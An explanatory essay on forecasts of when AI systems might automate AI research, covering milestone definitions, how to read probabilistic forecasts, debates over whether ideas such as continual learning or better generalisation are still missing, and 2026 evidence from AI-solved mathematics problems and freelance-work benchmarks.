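# When AI systems might do AI research on their own and improve themselves: forecasts, missing ideas and reasons for short or long timelines

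## What exactly are forecasters trying to date?

Forecasts of automated AI research estimate when AI systems will do AI research without human researchers, and so build their own successors. AI companies, independent research groups and individual writers publish these forecasts, and as of late 2026 their dates range from 2027 to 2040 and beyond. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives two reasons for concern about this automation: people would understand and control less of how new systems are developed, and they would have less time to respond to what those systems can do.

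Part of the spread in the dates is real disagreement about the technology. Part of it arises because people are dating different events.

### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Its core is a neural network, a very long list of adjustable numbers (the weights) that turn an input, such as a piece of text, into an output. In pretraining, the developer trains the network on an enormous quantity of text to predict each next word, or strictly each next fragment of a word. After every batch of text, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would have given the correct continuation a higher probability. Models learn a good deal of grammar and chemistry this way, without anyone programming it in, because both help with prediction. A UK government discussion paper on frontier AI attributes models' "sophisticated capabilities"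 to this simple exercise on diverse data.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A typical task is to fix a faulty program so that it passes its tests. Developers need many of these practice settings, called environments. One company employee at the Georgetown workshop described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand of them, far more than one person could have written.

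The company then deploys the model, increasingly as an agent. Software gives the model a goal, then runs each command the model writes and returns the result until the job is finished. An agent can work through a large body of code this way for hours. Its weights normally stay fixed throughout, so what it works out is unavailable later unless someone has saved it in a file or trained a new version on it.

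All this uses computation on specialised chips, or "compute" for short. Research uses compute too, because researchers usually test an idea by training a model with it.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides a researcher's work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that more mathematics in the pretraining text would improve a model's reasoning in general. The research team must decide whether the idea is worth a week of computing time. They must then write the code, assemble the text, spread the run over many machines and watch for failures. If the model scores better, they must work out whether its reasoning has improved or the gain comes from a quirk of one test. They use the answer to choose what to try next.

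Toner and colleagues sort much the same tasks by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret surprises and allocate compute, while research engineers write and debug code, keep experiments running and build datasets. In January 2026 they found AI most useful for the engineers' work. Choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, a skill the field calls research taste, is mainly the scientists' job.

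*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, divides research at a frontier company more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction and a person combines them. The ratings are the judgement of a few researchers, and Epoch AI concedes that future systems might make progress in ways unlike present human research. Even so, a list like this helps readers avoid the common mistake of concluding from rising scores on coding tests that AI can do nearly the whole job.

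### Assistance, full automation and the loop

An AI system is assisting when it writes a scientist's code or drafts an experiment, and nobody disputes that this happens. A successful researcher at the Georgetown workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, models did in half an hour what would have taken a person hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 describes agents that run experiments and, in some projects, propose and test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

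Full automation of AI research is the point at which AI systems can do all of the work, including setting priorities, which is much harder than completing one project. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that comes up with an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and drafts the paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and a single passable paper is little evidence of whether a system could decide what a laboratory should do for the next six months. Owen and Bye (2026) set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* by asking recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain,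 after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in chip time.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, a forecast Vernor Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity*.

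According to the AI Security Institute, people often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean the full automation of AI research, but either can occur without the other. Recursive self-improvement can begin while humans are still doing some of the research, if each model's help brings the next model sooner. Full automation need not lead to an intelligence explosion, because progress could still level off if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran simulations for its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Some runs reached superintelligence within months of automating research, while in others the explosion stalled until more compute arrived. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, grants that recursive self-improvement has no single moment of onset, but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has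 clearly begun.

### The ladder of milestones

The question "When will AI automate research?" is too vague to answer with a date, so the AI Futures Project has defined a series of narrower milestones, which other writers have adopted.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI |
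| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Its lead over the company's top human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are both defined by whether an employer would sooner give up its human workers than the AI. A company could pass either milestone while its people still contributed something, just as a farmer would have given up the horses rather than the tractor well before the horses became useless. The arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher is therefore close to full automation of AI research, but not quite the same thing.

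An Automated Coder makes experiments quicker to set up, but someone still has to choose good ones. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also choose the experiments, but may still be poor at other work, such as law. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is strong in those other fields too. A superintelligence must beat the best human by twice the margin by which the best human beats the median professional. If the median professional scored 50 and the best human 80, a superintelligence would need to score 140. Dates for superintelligence are rough because most kinds of work have no such scale.

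The looser term AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. This is close to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and the AI Futures Project treats the two as equivalent in its charts. Other people define AGI differently, which greatly affects the date they forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

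Some forecasts date an event rather than a capability. Mowshowitz's examples of what people mean by "timelines" include AI's first large effects in the physical world and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. OpenAI's announced goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 is a target, not a forecast. It is evidence of what the company is attempting and, more weakly, of what it expects.

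### Terms for speed and for learning

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. Acceleration is the factor by which overall AI progress outpaces an earlier period, and it is smaller than the uplift that produces it. A baker shows why. A loaf takes an hour of handwork and an hour of rising and baking. A machine that halves the handwork gives an uplift of 2, but the loaf now takes an hour and a half instead of two hours, an acceleration of only 1.33. In general, if handwork makes up a share *h* of the time and the uplift is *u*, then

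acceleration = 1 / (1 − *h* + *h*/*u*).

Even with infinitely fast hands, this baker would only double the pace, and an acceleration of 1.7 would take an uplift of nearly 6. In AI research, the time experiments spend running on chips corresponds to the time bread spends in the oven. The calculation is crude, since a laboratory with abundant labour can also choose its experiments better and waste less compute. But it explains why Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an acceleration of 1.7 is a much bigger deal than staff who are 1.7 times as productive.

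Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A developer who doubles the computation and finds a method that needs a third as much for the same result has six times the effective compute. Forecasters like the measure because it combines progress in hardware and algorithms in a single number.

Three more terms describe how well a system learns:

- **Generalisation** is performing well on tasks and situations unlike those in training. Someone who learned to drive a small car on dry streets, and who copes with a hired van in snow, has generalised.
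- **Sample efficiency** is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given skill. One teenager is ready for the driving test after thirty hours at the wheel and another after ninety; the quicker one is more sample-efficient.
- **Continual learning** is lasting learning from experience during use, without waiting for a new training run. A new waiter knows the regulars' orders by Friday. A waiter who woke each morning with no memory of the restaurant could get by with a good notebook, which is roughly how an agent with fixed weights manages.

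People disagree about whether present methods can supply enough of these abilities. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is unconvinced by most alleged limits of current AI, but in December 2025 he named continual learning and data efficiency as the two that seemed especially plausible.

### Reading a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 8% in 2030, 20% spread evenly over the following five years, and 30% later than that or never. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2028. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2030. The chance of arrival before 2030 is 42%. A journalist could, with some basis, report this one forecast as "2028", "2030" or "probably not this decade".

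Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of rapid automation, as its predicted date. The group later added a note that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were somewhat later. In this field, the median tends to fall after the most likely year because delay has no upper limit. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, put a 10% chance on the automation of coding by mid-2027 and a 50% chance by mid-2032, but did not reach 90% until 2085.

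Forecasts can even depend on how the question is asked. The 2023 survey produced very different results when it asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year than when it asked for the year matching a given probability. The wording of deadlines also matters, because "by 2028" may or may not include 2028, while "before 2028" ends on 31 December 2027.

Some forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". To turn this into an unconditional forecast, a reader has to estimate the chance of such a slowdown, which depends on politics. If a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by some deadline without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule it out, the overall chance is 0.75 × 0.60, or 45%. Until the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters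 had not settled whether their forecasts assumed no slowdown or accounted for the chance of one.

Two forecasters can give different dates and still agree, because they may be dating different milestones. Suppose Ana says 2028 and Ben says 2032, but Ana is giving her median for the Automated Coder and Ben is giving his for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. If both expect the Automated Coder in 2028, the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2030 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2032, assuming nobody deliberately slows the work, they agree on every milestone. The same two dates could also come from forecasters who disagree by eight years. If Ana's 2028 were for Top-Expert-Dominating AI and Ben's 2032 were for the Automated Coder, and Ben still expected four years between the two, he would expect Top-Expert-Dominating AI in 2036, eight years later than Ana.

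## Are one or two new ideas still needed, and which?

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and now chair of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is the best-known proponent of the view that new ideas are still needed. In December 2025 he said that AGI would probably take one or two more big breakthroughs and was five to ten years away. He said the same in January 2026, in an interview that Kantrowitz (2026) published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. His candidates were continual learning, better memory, long-term planning and more efficient use of the context window, which is the text or other data that a model can process at once.

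In this section, a conceptual breakthrough is a new idea that gives AI an ability it would not have gained in the same period from more computing power and refinement of known methods. The definition excludes refinement because laboratories do it all the time and Hassabis counts it as part of scaling. It is hard to apply even in hindsight, since nobody can rerun the same years without the idea.

Hassabis held this view tentatively. He told Kantrowitz that scaling existing ideas might be enough, and that he would bet against it only if pushed. He was sure that large models of the current kind would be a key component of AGI, but unsure whether they would be the only one. He also set a very high bar for AGI, requiring it to have all human cognitive abilities, including those of Einstein and Mozart, and to match human physical skill.

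### Hassabis's changing date

By late April 2026 Hassabis was predicting AGI in 2030. He put the odds that one or two big ideas were still missing at "about 50-50", according to the transcript in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026). Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that by May he was increasingly confident that the industry was on the right technical path. That same week he told an audience at Stanford that AGI would come in 2030, plus or minus a year (transcribed in McDowell, 2026). In a summer interview he predicted two to five years, according to The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*. In October he told the *Wall Street Journal* two to three years, adding "I'm updating nearer and nearer", according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

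| When he spoke | Time to AGI | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | "2030 or something like this" | About 2030 |
| May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| Summer 2026 | Two to five years | 2028–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The press reported October's figure as a cut from "three to five years" earlier in 2026, though Kanchwala notes that accounts of the earlier figures conflict. October's window lies wholly inside the one Hassabis gave in January 2025, so some of the shortening in 2026 reversed a lengthening in 2025. He seldom attaches probabilities to these ranges. In 2025 he gave a "maybe 50%" chance of AGI in the next five to ten years, which is a much weaker claim than saying that AGI is five to ten years off.

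The reports of the October interview do not suggest that Hassabis thinks someone has found the missing idea. Hunt (2026), in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*, calls the technical progress behind the new estimate an open question. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) attributes the estimate partly to the progress of agents. According to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the interview, Hassabis still thinks that AGI must think consistently and have original ideas, unlike today's models. Most likely, he has become less sure that a breakthrough is needed, and expects any that is needed to come soon. His shorter forecast alone doesn't show that he is less sure, because he could still be certain that an idea is missing and expect it sooner.

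### Continual learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the fullest popular case for this candidate in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent about a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. They did passable work on the first day and were no better after weeks of correction. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, a beginner who could not learn to play from notes alone, however good they were.

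Current systems rely on substitutes. Besides saving notes, an agent keeps recent work in its context window, and some agent software condenses the notes overnight. Hassabis agreed with his April interviewer that this was "duct tape". He pointed out that a window of a million tokens (word fragments) holds only about twenty minutes of live video. Even with unlimited storage, the system must still find the one item that matters for the decision at hand, and that search takes computation. The brain is more selective, replaying important episodes during sleep and working them into what it already knows. DeepMind used this idea in 2013 for a program that learned Atari games by replaying its past experience, but a game is a much more orderly setting to learn in than an office.

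The obvious remedy is to let the weights change during use. But the same weights support many skills, so adjusting them to learn something new can damage what the model learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Changing the weights during use would also be commercially difficult, because a company that serves millions of customers from one set of weights would have to keep many diverging copies, and its safety tests would apply only to the version it had tested.

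AI research needs continual learning less than most jobs do. Laboratories already keep their code, logs and results in a form that a new agent can read, and they can train the next model on that record. But the record tends to leave out an experienced researcher's sense that a curve looks wrong. Hassabis thinks the lack of continual learning is one of the things preventing agents from doing full tasks, and a six-month research project is one such task.

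A fair test of whether AI can learn on the job would have an agent work in one role for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy of the same model that has all the agent's notes. If the agent outperforms the copy by as much as an experienced employee outperforms a well-briefed newcomer, and has lost none of its older skills, then it has learned something that notes cannot convey.

In the June essay, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032. By December 2025 he expected the ability to develop gradually, with a first version within about a year and human-level learning perhaps five to ten years away. He shortened his forecasts sharply in November 2026, largely because of AI's advances in mathematics.

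### Generalisation and sample efficiency

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the deeper problem is generalisation. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described two students of competitive programming, one who practises for ten thousand hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for a hundred hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

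This would explain why a model can do very well on hard tests and still be frustrating to use for real work. Sutskever gave the example of a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when it fixes the second. He suspected that developers unintentionally choose training tasks that resemble the public tests. That would do little harm if what models learned carried over well to other work.

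Developers currently broaden training until few tasks are unfamiliar to the model. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by early adolescence, whereas developers train large models on more than ten trillion, about a hundred thousand times as many. This comparison slightly exaggerates the models' disadvantage, because evolution has already shaped the child's brain and the models learn far more subjects and languages. Still, people learn to drive in tens of hours. Sutskever takes human learning as proof that a better method exists. He said he had ideas about what it was but could not discuss them freely, so outsiders cannot evaluate them. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person, and goes on to surpass people, was 5 to 20 years away.

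How much AI research needs sample efficiency depends on the task. For work that a computer can grade, such as making a program run faster, a developer can pay for millions of practice attempts, so poor sample efficiency only raises the cost. But the largest training runs are very expensive and a laboratory completes only a few a year, so whoever plans them must learn a lot from a few examples. If good judgement learned on small runs does not carry over to large ones, poor sample efficiency is a real obstacle to automating the most consequential decisions in the field.

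In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, told Patel that coding agents had been of little use in writing nanochat, his compact program for training a chatbot from scratch. They kept using standard patterns where he had deliberately departed from them. Karpathy himself connected this to automated AI research, since new research code is code that nobody has written before. Because of this and other failings, including the lack of continual learning, he expected agents to need about a decade to become dependable colleagues.

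That evidence was soon out of date. By January 2026, Karpathy reported that agents wrote most of his code. In March he let an agent experiment on nanochat's training for about two days, and it found roughly twenty changes that together cut the training time by around 11%. The agent was tuning an existing program against a score it could check every few minutes, so the result does not refute his point about novel design, though it suggests that much of AI research never required it.

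Human-like generalisation would be fairly easy to recognise. Researchers could give a model a subject invented after its training, such as a programming language with a short manual, and count the examples it needs to become competent. If it needs no more than a capable person does, across many such subjects, then it generalises as well as people do.

### World models

A world model is an internal model of how things behave, which a system can use to predict what will happen, especially as a result of its own actions. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think that language models lack a proper one. They go much further than Hassabis and consider language models a dead end for reaching human-level intelligence.

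LeCun objects to both what current systems are trained on and what they predict. He argues that text captures only a small part of what a small child learns by watching objects fall, so a system should learn from video and other sensory data. It should also predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than details such as the movement of every leaf. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to build such systems, and his company, AMI Labs, raised about a billion dollars in March 2026. The funding shows that investors take the approach seriously, but it doesn't yet show that the approach works.

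Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. In his view, the model has no goal in the world and gets no feedback in ordinary use when it is wrong. He wants agents that learn from the consequences of their actions throughout their lives. Reinforcement learning has weakened part of this objection, because when a model's program fails its tests, training adjusts the weights in response to what the model did. But this learning stops when the company deploys the model, and that part of Sutton's objection is the same as the argument for continual learning.

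Hassabis rejects the "dead end" view but agrees with some of the criticism behind it. He considers a video generator a rough world model because it must capture how liquids and solid objects move well enough to look real. In May 2026 he told Semafor that planning in images as well as words was "almost certainly going to be needed", though he said AI might find a way around it. AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！* (2026), a Chinese account of a June talk, reports that he doubts models that improve themselves through text and code alone can lead to AGI.

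A physical world model is the weakest of the candidates as a requirement for AI research, because the work happens on computers. An automated researcher does need to predict how changing the data will affect a training run, but it can test that by training a small version. A system would have a physical world model when it could predict the result of an unfamiliar action, such as pulling the bottom box out of a lopsided stack, and could act on such predictions as successfully as a person does. A laboratory could automate its research on language models without building a system close to that.

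### Long-range planning

Hassabis's example of a long plan is taking a four-year degree to get a better job in ten years. He told Kantrowitz that people do this "quite effortlessly". An AI agent gets through a long job by writing out its reasoning, keeping a list of steps and relying on the surrounding software to return it to the list when it strays.

Errors accumulate over a long job. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the agent never recovers from a mistake, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p* to the power *n*. At 99% reliability per step, the agent completes a hundred steps only 37% of the time. If it catches nine in ten of its errors and redoes those steps correctly, the failure rate per step drops to 0.1%, and it completes the same job about 90% of the time. A modest improvement in self-checking can therefore make it look as if the agent has suddenly learned to plan.

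Hassabis has seen this kind of checking fail in chess. Sometimes Google's Gemini identifies a move as a blunder, finds nothing better and plays it anyway. In April he called such gaps huge, but said "one or two tweaks" might fix them. That makes it doubtful that planning needs a conceptual breakthrough, though Hassabis himself listed it as a candidate for one.

AI research needs planning, because a research programme runs for months and its early results usually force changes to the plan. In April, Hassabis said he had seen people run dozens of agents for forty hours, but he was not sure the output had yet justified the effort. Longer unattended runs would be weak evidence that agents can plan, since an agent can spend a month working on the wrong thing. Better evidence would be an agent that, given a fixed budget and a broad goal, drops a failing approach about as early as a good research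 lead would and gets comparable results.

### Original hypotheses

Among possible missing ideas, Hassabis most often mentions the ability to pose a question worth answering. He said in January that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than proving a conjecture. 图灵人工智能's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), a Chinese report published in June, presents learning to ask questions as the next hurdle for large models.

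Hassabis proposes the "Einstein test" as a measure. In InternetUA's version, developers train a system only on knowledge available before 1901 and see whether it can reproduce Einstein's papers of 1905. Kanchwala gives a cut-off of 1911, with general relativity as the target. The surviving text from before either date is a small fraction of what developers now use to train a leading model, so a system might fail because it had too little to learn from. The test would then measure sample efficiency as much as originality. Almost every physicist alive in 1905 also failed to meet this standard. Hassabis answers that some human brains have managed it, so a system with the full human range must be able to as well.

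Current systems can use search instead of inspired guesses. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model proposes many changes to a program, an automatic grader scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next round. The method has found new results and works wherever people can specify in advance what counts as better, but it doesn't help them decide what to grade.

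Most published AI research is far less original than Einstein's work, and an automated researcher could be very useful with the originality of a good doctoral student. Even that standard is not trivial, as the poor results in Owen and Bye's experiment suggest. A practical sign that AI systems had met it would be that experts chose to fund research directions the systems proposed, without knowing the source, and that those directions succeeded as often as the experts' own.

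### The case that known methods are enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, doubts that any of these gaps requires a new idea. At Davos in January 2025, in remarks cited by Kanchwala, he predicted that AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything within two to three years. He and Hassabis debated the matter there a year later, in a session that the World Economic Forum published as *The Day After AGI*. Amodei's approach is to make models good at coding and AI research, then use them to build the next models faster. He thought that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. Hassabis replied that code and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the answers, and that it remained to be seen whether models could build their successors without people involved.

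Amodei explained his view in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He has believed since about 2017 that progress depends much less on clever techniques than on a few ingredients, chiefly computing power, plenty of broad data, and a training objective that keeps rewarding further effort. He said critics have repeatedly claimed that language models could never do something, such as grasp meaning or reason, and larger models with more training have then done it. He expects generalisation in reinforcement learning to improve as it did in pretraining, where models generalised much better once they learned from a broad sweep of the internet instead of narrow collections of text. On this view, a laboratory can train a model on many kinds of practice task so that it learns the general skill behind them, without covering every job in the economy.

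Amodei also thinks continual learning may prove unnecessary. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or fifty hours of reading, which is more than a new employee reads in the first week. A model can take it all in and use it immediately. Longer context windows are mainly an engineering problem, because developers must train models on longer material and find the memory to serve them. For programming, the code is already a written record of what previous workers learned. If models do need to learn during use, he thinks researchers might well solve the problem within a year or two.

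Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, both researchers at Anthropic, said in May 2025 that they expected most office work to be automated within about five years even if algorithms stopped improving, because companies could still collect examples of each kind of work and train models on them. If so, poor generalisation would make automation more expensive but would not prevent it. Patel objected in December that if the laboratories were close to a system that learns like a person, they would have little reason to pay so much to teach today's models one skill at a time. But a company might do both, because teaching the skills earns money now and the better learner may arrive a year later than expected.

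In a survey of 475 people, mostly academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published the survey in March 2025 through its panel on the future of AI research. The result is now mainly of historical interest because "current" meant the methods of the time. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning had only just become important then, and someone who answered "unlikely" might consider it one of the missing ideas.

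Both camps can claim reasoning models as support. Amodei sees them as a continuation of the existing approach, while someone with Hassabis's outlook could call them an innovation that scaling alone would not have produced. Some of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a breakthrough rather than a refinement, which matters less for a forecast than it seems to. It matters more whether laboratories can close the remaining gaps with the steady, well-funded work they already know how to do. The record of the past few years favours Amodei on that question, though the remaining gaps may have lasted because they are harder.

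### Does automated AI research need the same ideas?

AGI as Hassabis defines it could do everything an AI researcher does, and could also found a school of painting and play sport. If he is right to expect it in 2028 or 2029, AI capable of doing all AI research will exist by then at the latest. But his claim about breakthroughs doesn't necessarily apply to AI research, because AGI might need a new idea only for abilities that AI research doesn't require.

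Even if AGI needs a breakthrough, automated AI research may not, because much of AI research is engineering with checkable results. An agent can test whether a change to the training code lowers the error, and trying a thousand changes can make up for a lack of insight. Karpathy's agent improved nanochat this way. The argument is weaker for larger experiments, because nobody can try a thousand variants of the largest training run. It also applies less to choosing goals, where there is no automatic score and the result may take a year to judge.

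The inference also fails if automated researchers find the missing idea themselves. Suppose that continual learning will be solved on the 200th serious attempt, and that the field makes 20 attempts a year. People alone would need ten years, but they would need only two and a half if AI help quadrupled the rate and there were enough chips to run the extra experiments. AI would not have to come up with the ideas, since people could supply them while AI did the rest of the work. In May 2026 Hassabis described the situation as "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive but systems do not yet improve on their own.

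This way around the problem has limits. If the missing ability is good judgement about what to try, systems without it will produce many more attempts but not better ones. Some ideas are also slow to test, however cheap labour becomes. For example, testing whether an agent still benefits from what it learned five months earlier may take five months, although simulated work could shorten the wait.

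How much a breakthrough matters therefore depends on the milestone. An Automated Coder seems to need none of the five abilities at full human level, because its work is the easiest to check and practise. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also choose well among expensive experiments, so poor sample efficiency or weak long-range planning could delay it, but the lack of a physical world model almost certainly would not. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to master fields where practice is scarce and feedback comes late, and Hassabis's original claim is most plausible for this milestone.

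## How well do current systems generalise beyond their training?

No model can have memorised the answer to an open problem, so the open problems that models solved in 2026 are the best public evidence that AI systems can go beyond their training data. In July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), this did not necessarily mean that AI would advance research, because Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers. The mathematician Daniel Litt, interviewed early in 2026 for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, still thought an Olympiad gold medal was a good baseline for what to expect of the best models. In June 2026 the best of them correctly answered six or seven of ten research-level questions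 in a test called First Proof, according to Howlett's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (2026). By the autumn, models were solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

### Open problems in mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

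One of these computer-checked proofs concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. Mathematicians had excluded zeros only from a sliver at each edge of the strip, which gets narrower further up. The model's proof excludes them from an eighth of the strip's width on each side.

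Its 199-page proof introduces a new sieve, a way of estimating how many numbers remain after removing those with certain factors. The main advance was combining two existing methods of comparison. Opinions differ on how original this was. Leech and colleagues quote one verdict of "nothing much", while the number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had imagined proving without the full Riemann hypothesis. djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, settled the full hypothesis on 20 November.

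Both verdicts can be right, since a system can combine known ingredients in a way that nobody had managed before. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found a favourite trick from his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick is borrowed from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. Recognising that a tool from one field fits a problem in another is an advanced form of generalisation, and good researchers are valued for it.

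Another of the model's proofs concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. To extend that result to fractions, they wanted a particular kind of formula that would pick out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof reaches the result for fractions without such a formula, using two other new theorems from the same release.

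Only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results are counterexamples, which doesn't support the suspicion that AI succeeds mostly by checking cases until one breaks a conjecture. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that, among the 300 most discussed, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Of the top 100 problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. This count includes results by people who had heavy AI help, so it is a better measure of what mathematicians and AI can do together than of what AI can do alone.

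When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many problems the model had attempted without success. The October release did give a total, and the model had fully solved about 6% of the problems. That rate would have seemed absurdly high in 2025 for problems that specialists had left open, but a laboratory that needs the answer to one particular question can't count on the model to solve it.

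### What the elliptic-curve race adds

An elliptic curve is an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. A fixed rule combines any two solutions that are fractions into another such solution, and the curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the rest. Curves of high rank are very rare. Noam Elkies found one of rank at least 28 in 2006, and it took people 18 years to beat it (Spektrum, *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*). In late summer 2026, Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31. It beat the old record within days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. In October, Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li took the record back with a curve of rank at least 32 (theHigherGeometer, 2026).

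Quanta's November report on the race presented it as a sign of AI's current limits. The AI-assisted searches relied on a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006, and neither people nor AI systems have settled whether ranks can grow forever. Finding the next curve suits AI systems because a program can check any candidate, which is why Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes the search for high-rank curves in its collection of open problems. Explaining why high-rank curves exist, or why ranks eventually stop growing if they do, would take a different kind of work. Still, one unsettled question is weak evidence of AI's limits when the same generation of models was finding new arguments elsewhere in number theory.

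### Paid projects and elementary questions

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. Clients often describe such projects less precisely than mathematicians state their problems. People judge whether an agent's work is at least as good as what a human professional delivered. The best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the index was released. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

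This rise matters because people graded the projects, so AI's gains are not limited to work that can be graded automatically. It is weaker evidence of generalisation, because developers may have trained the newer models on similar projects, and outsiders cannot tell how much that contributed. The models' abilities are also uneven. An internal version of Astra solved ten mathematical problems that had seen no progress for a decade, yet the released model does worse than a freelancer on about four projects in five.

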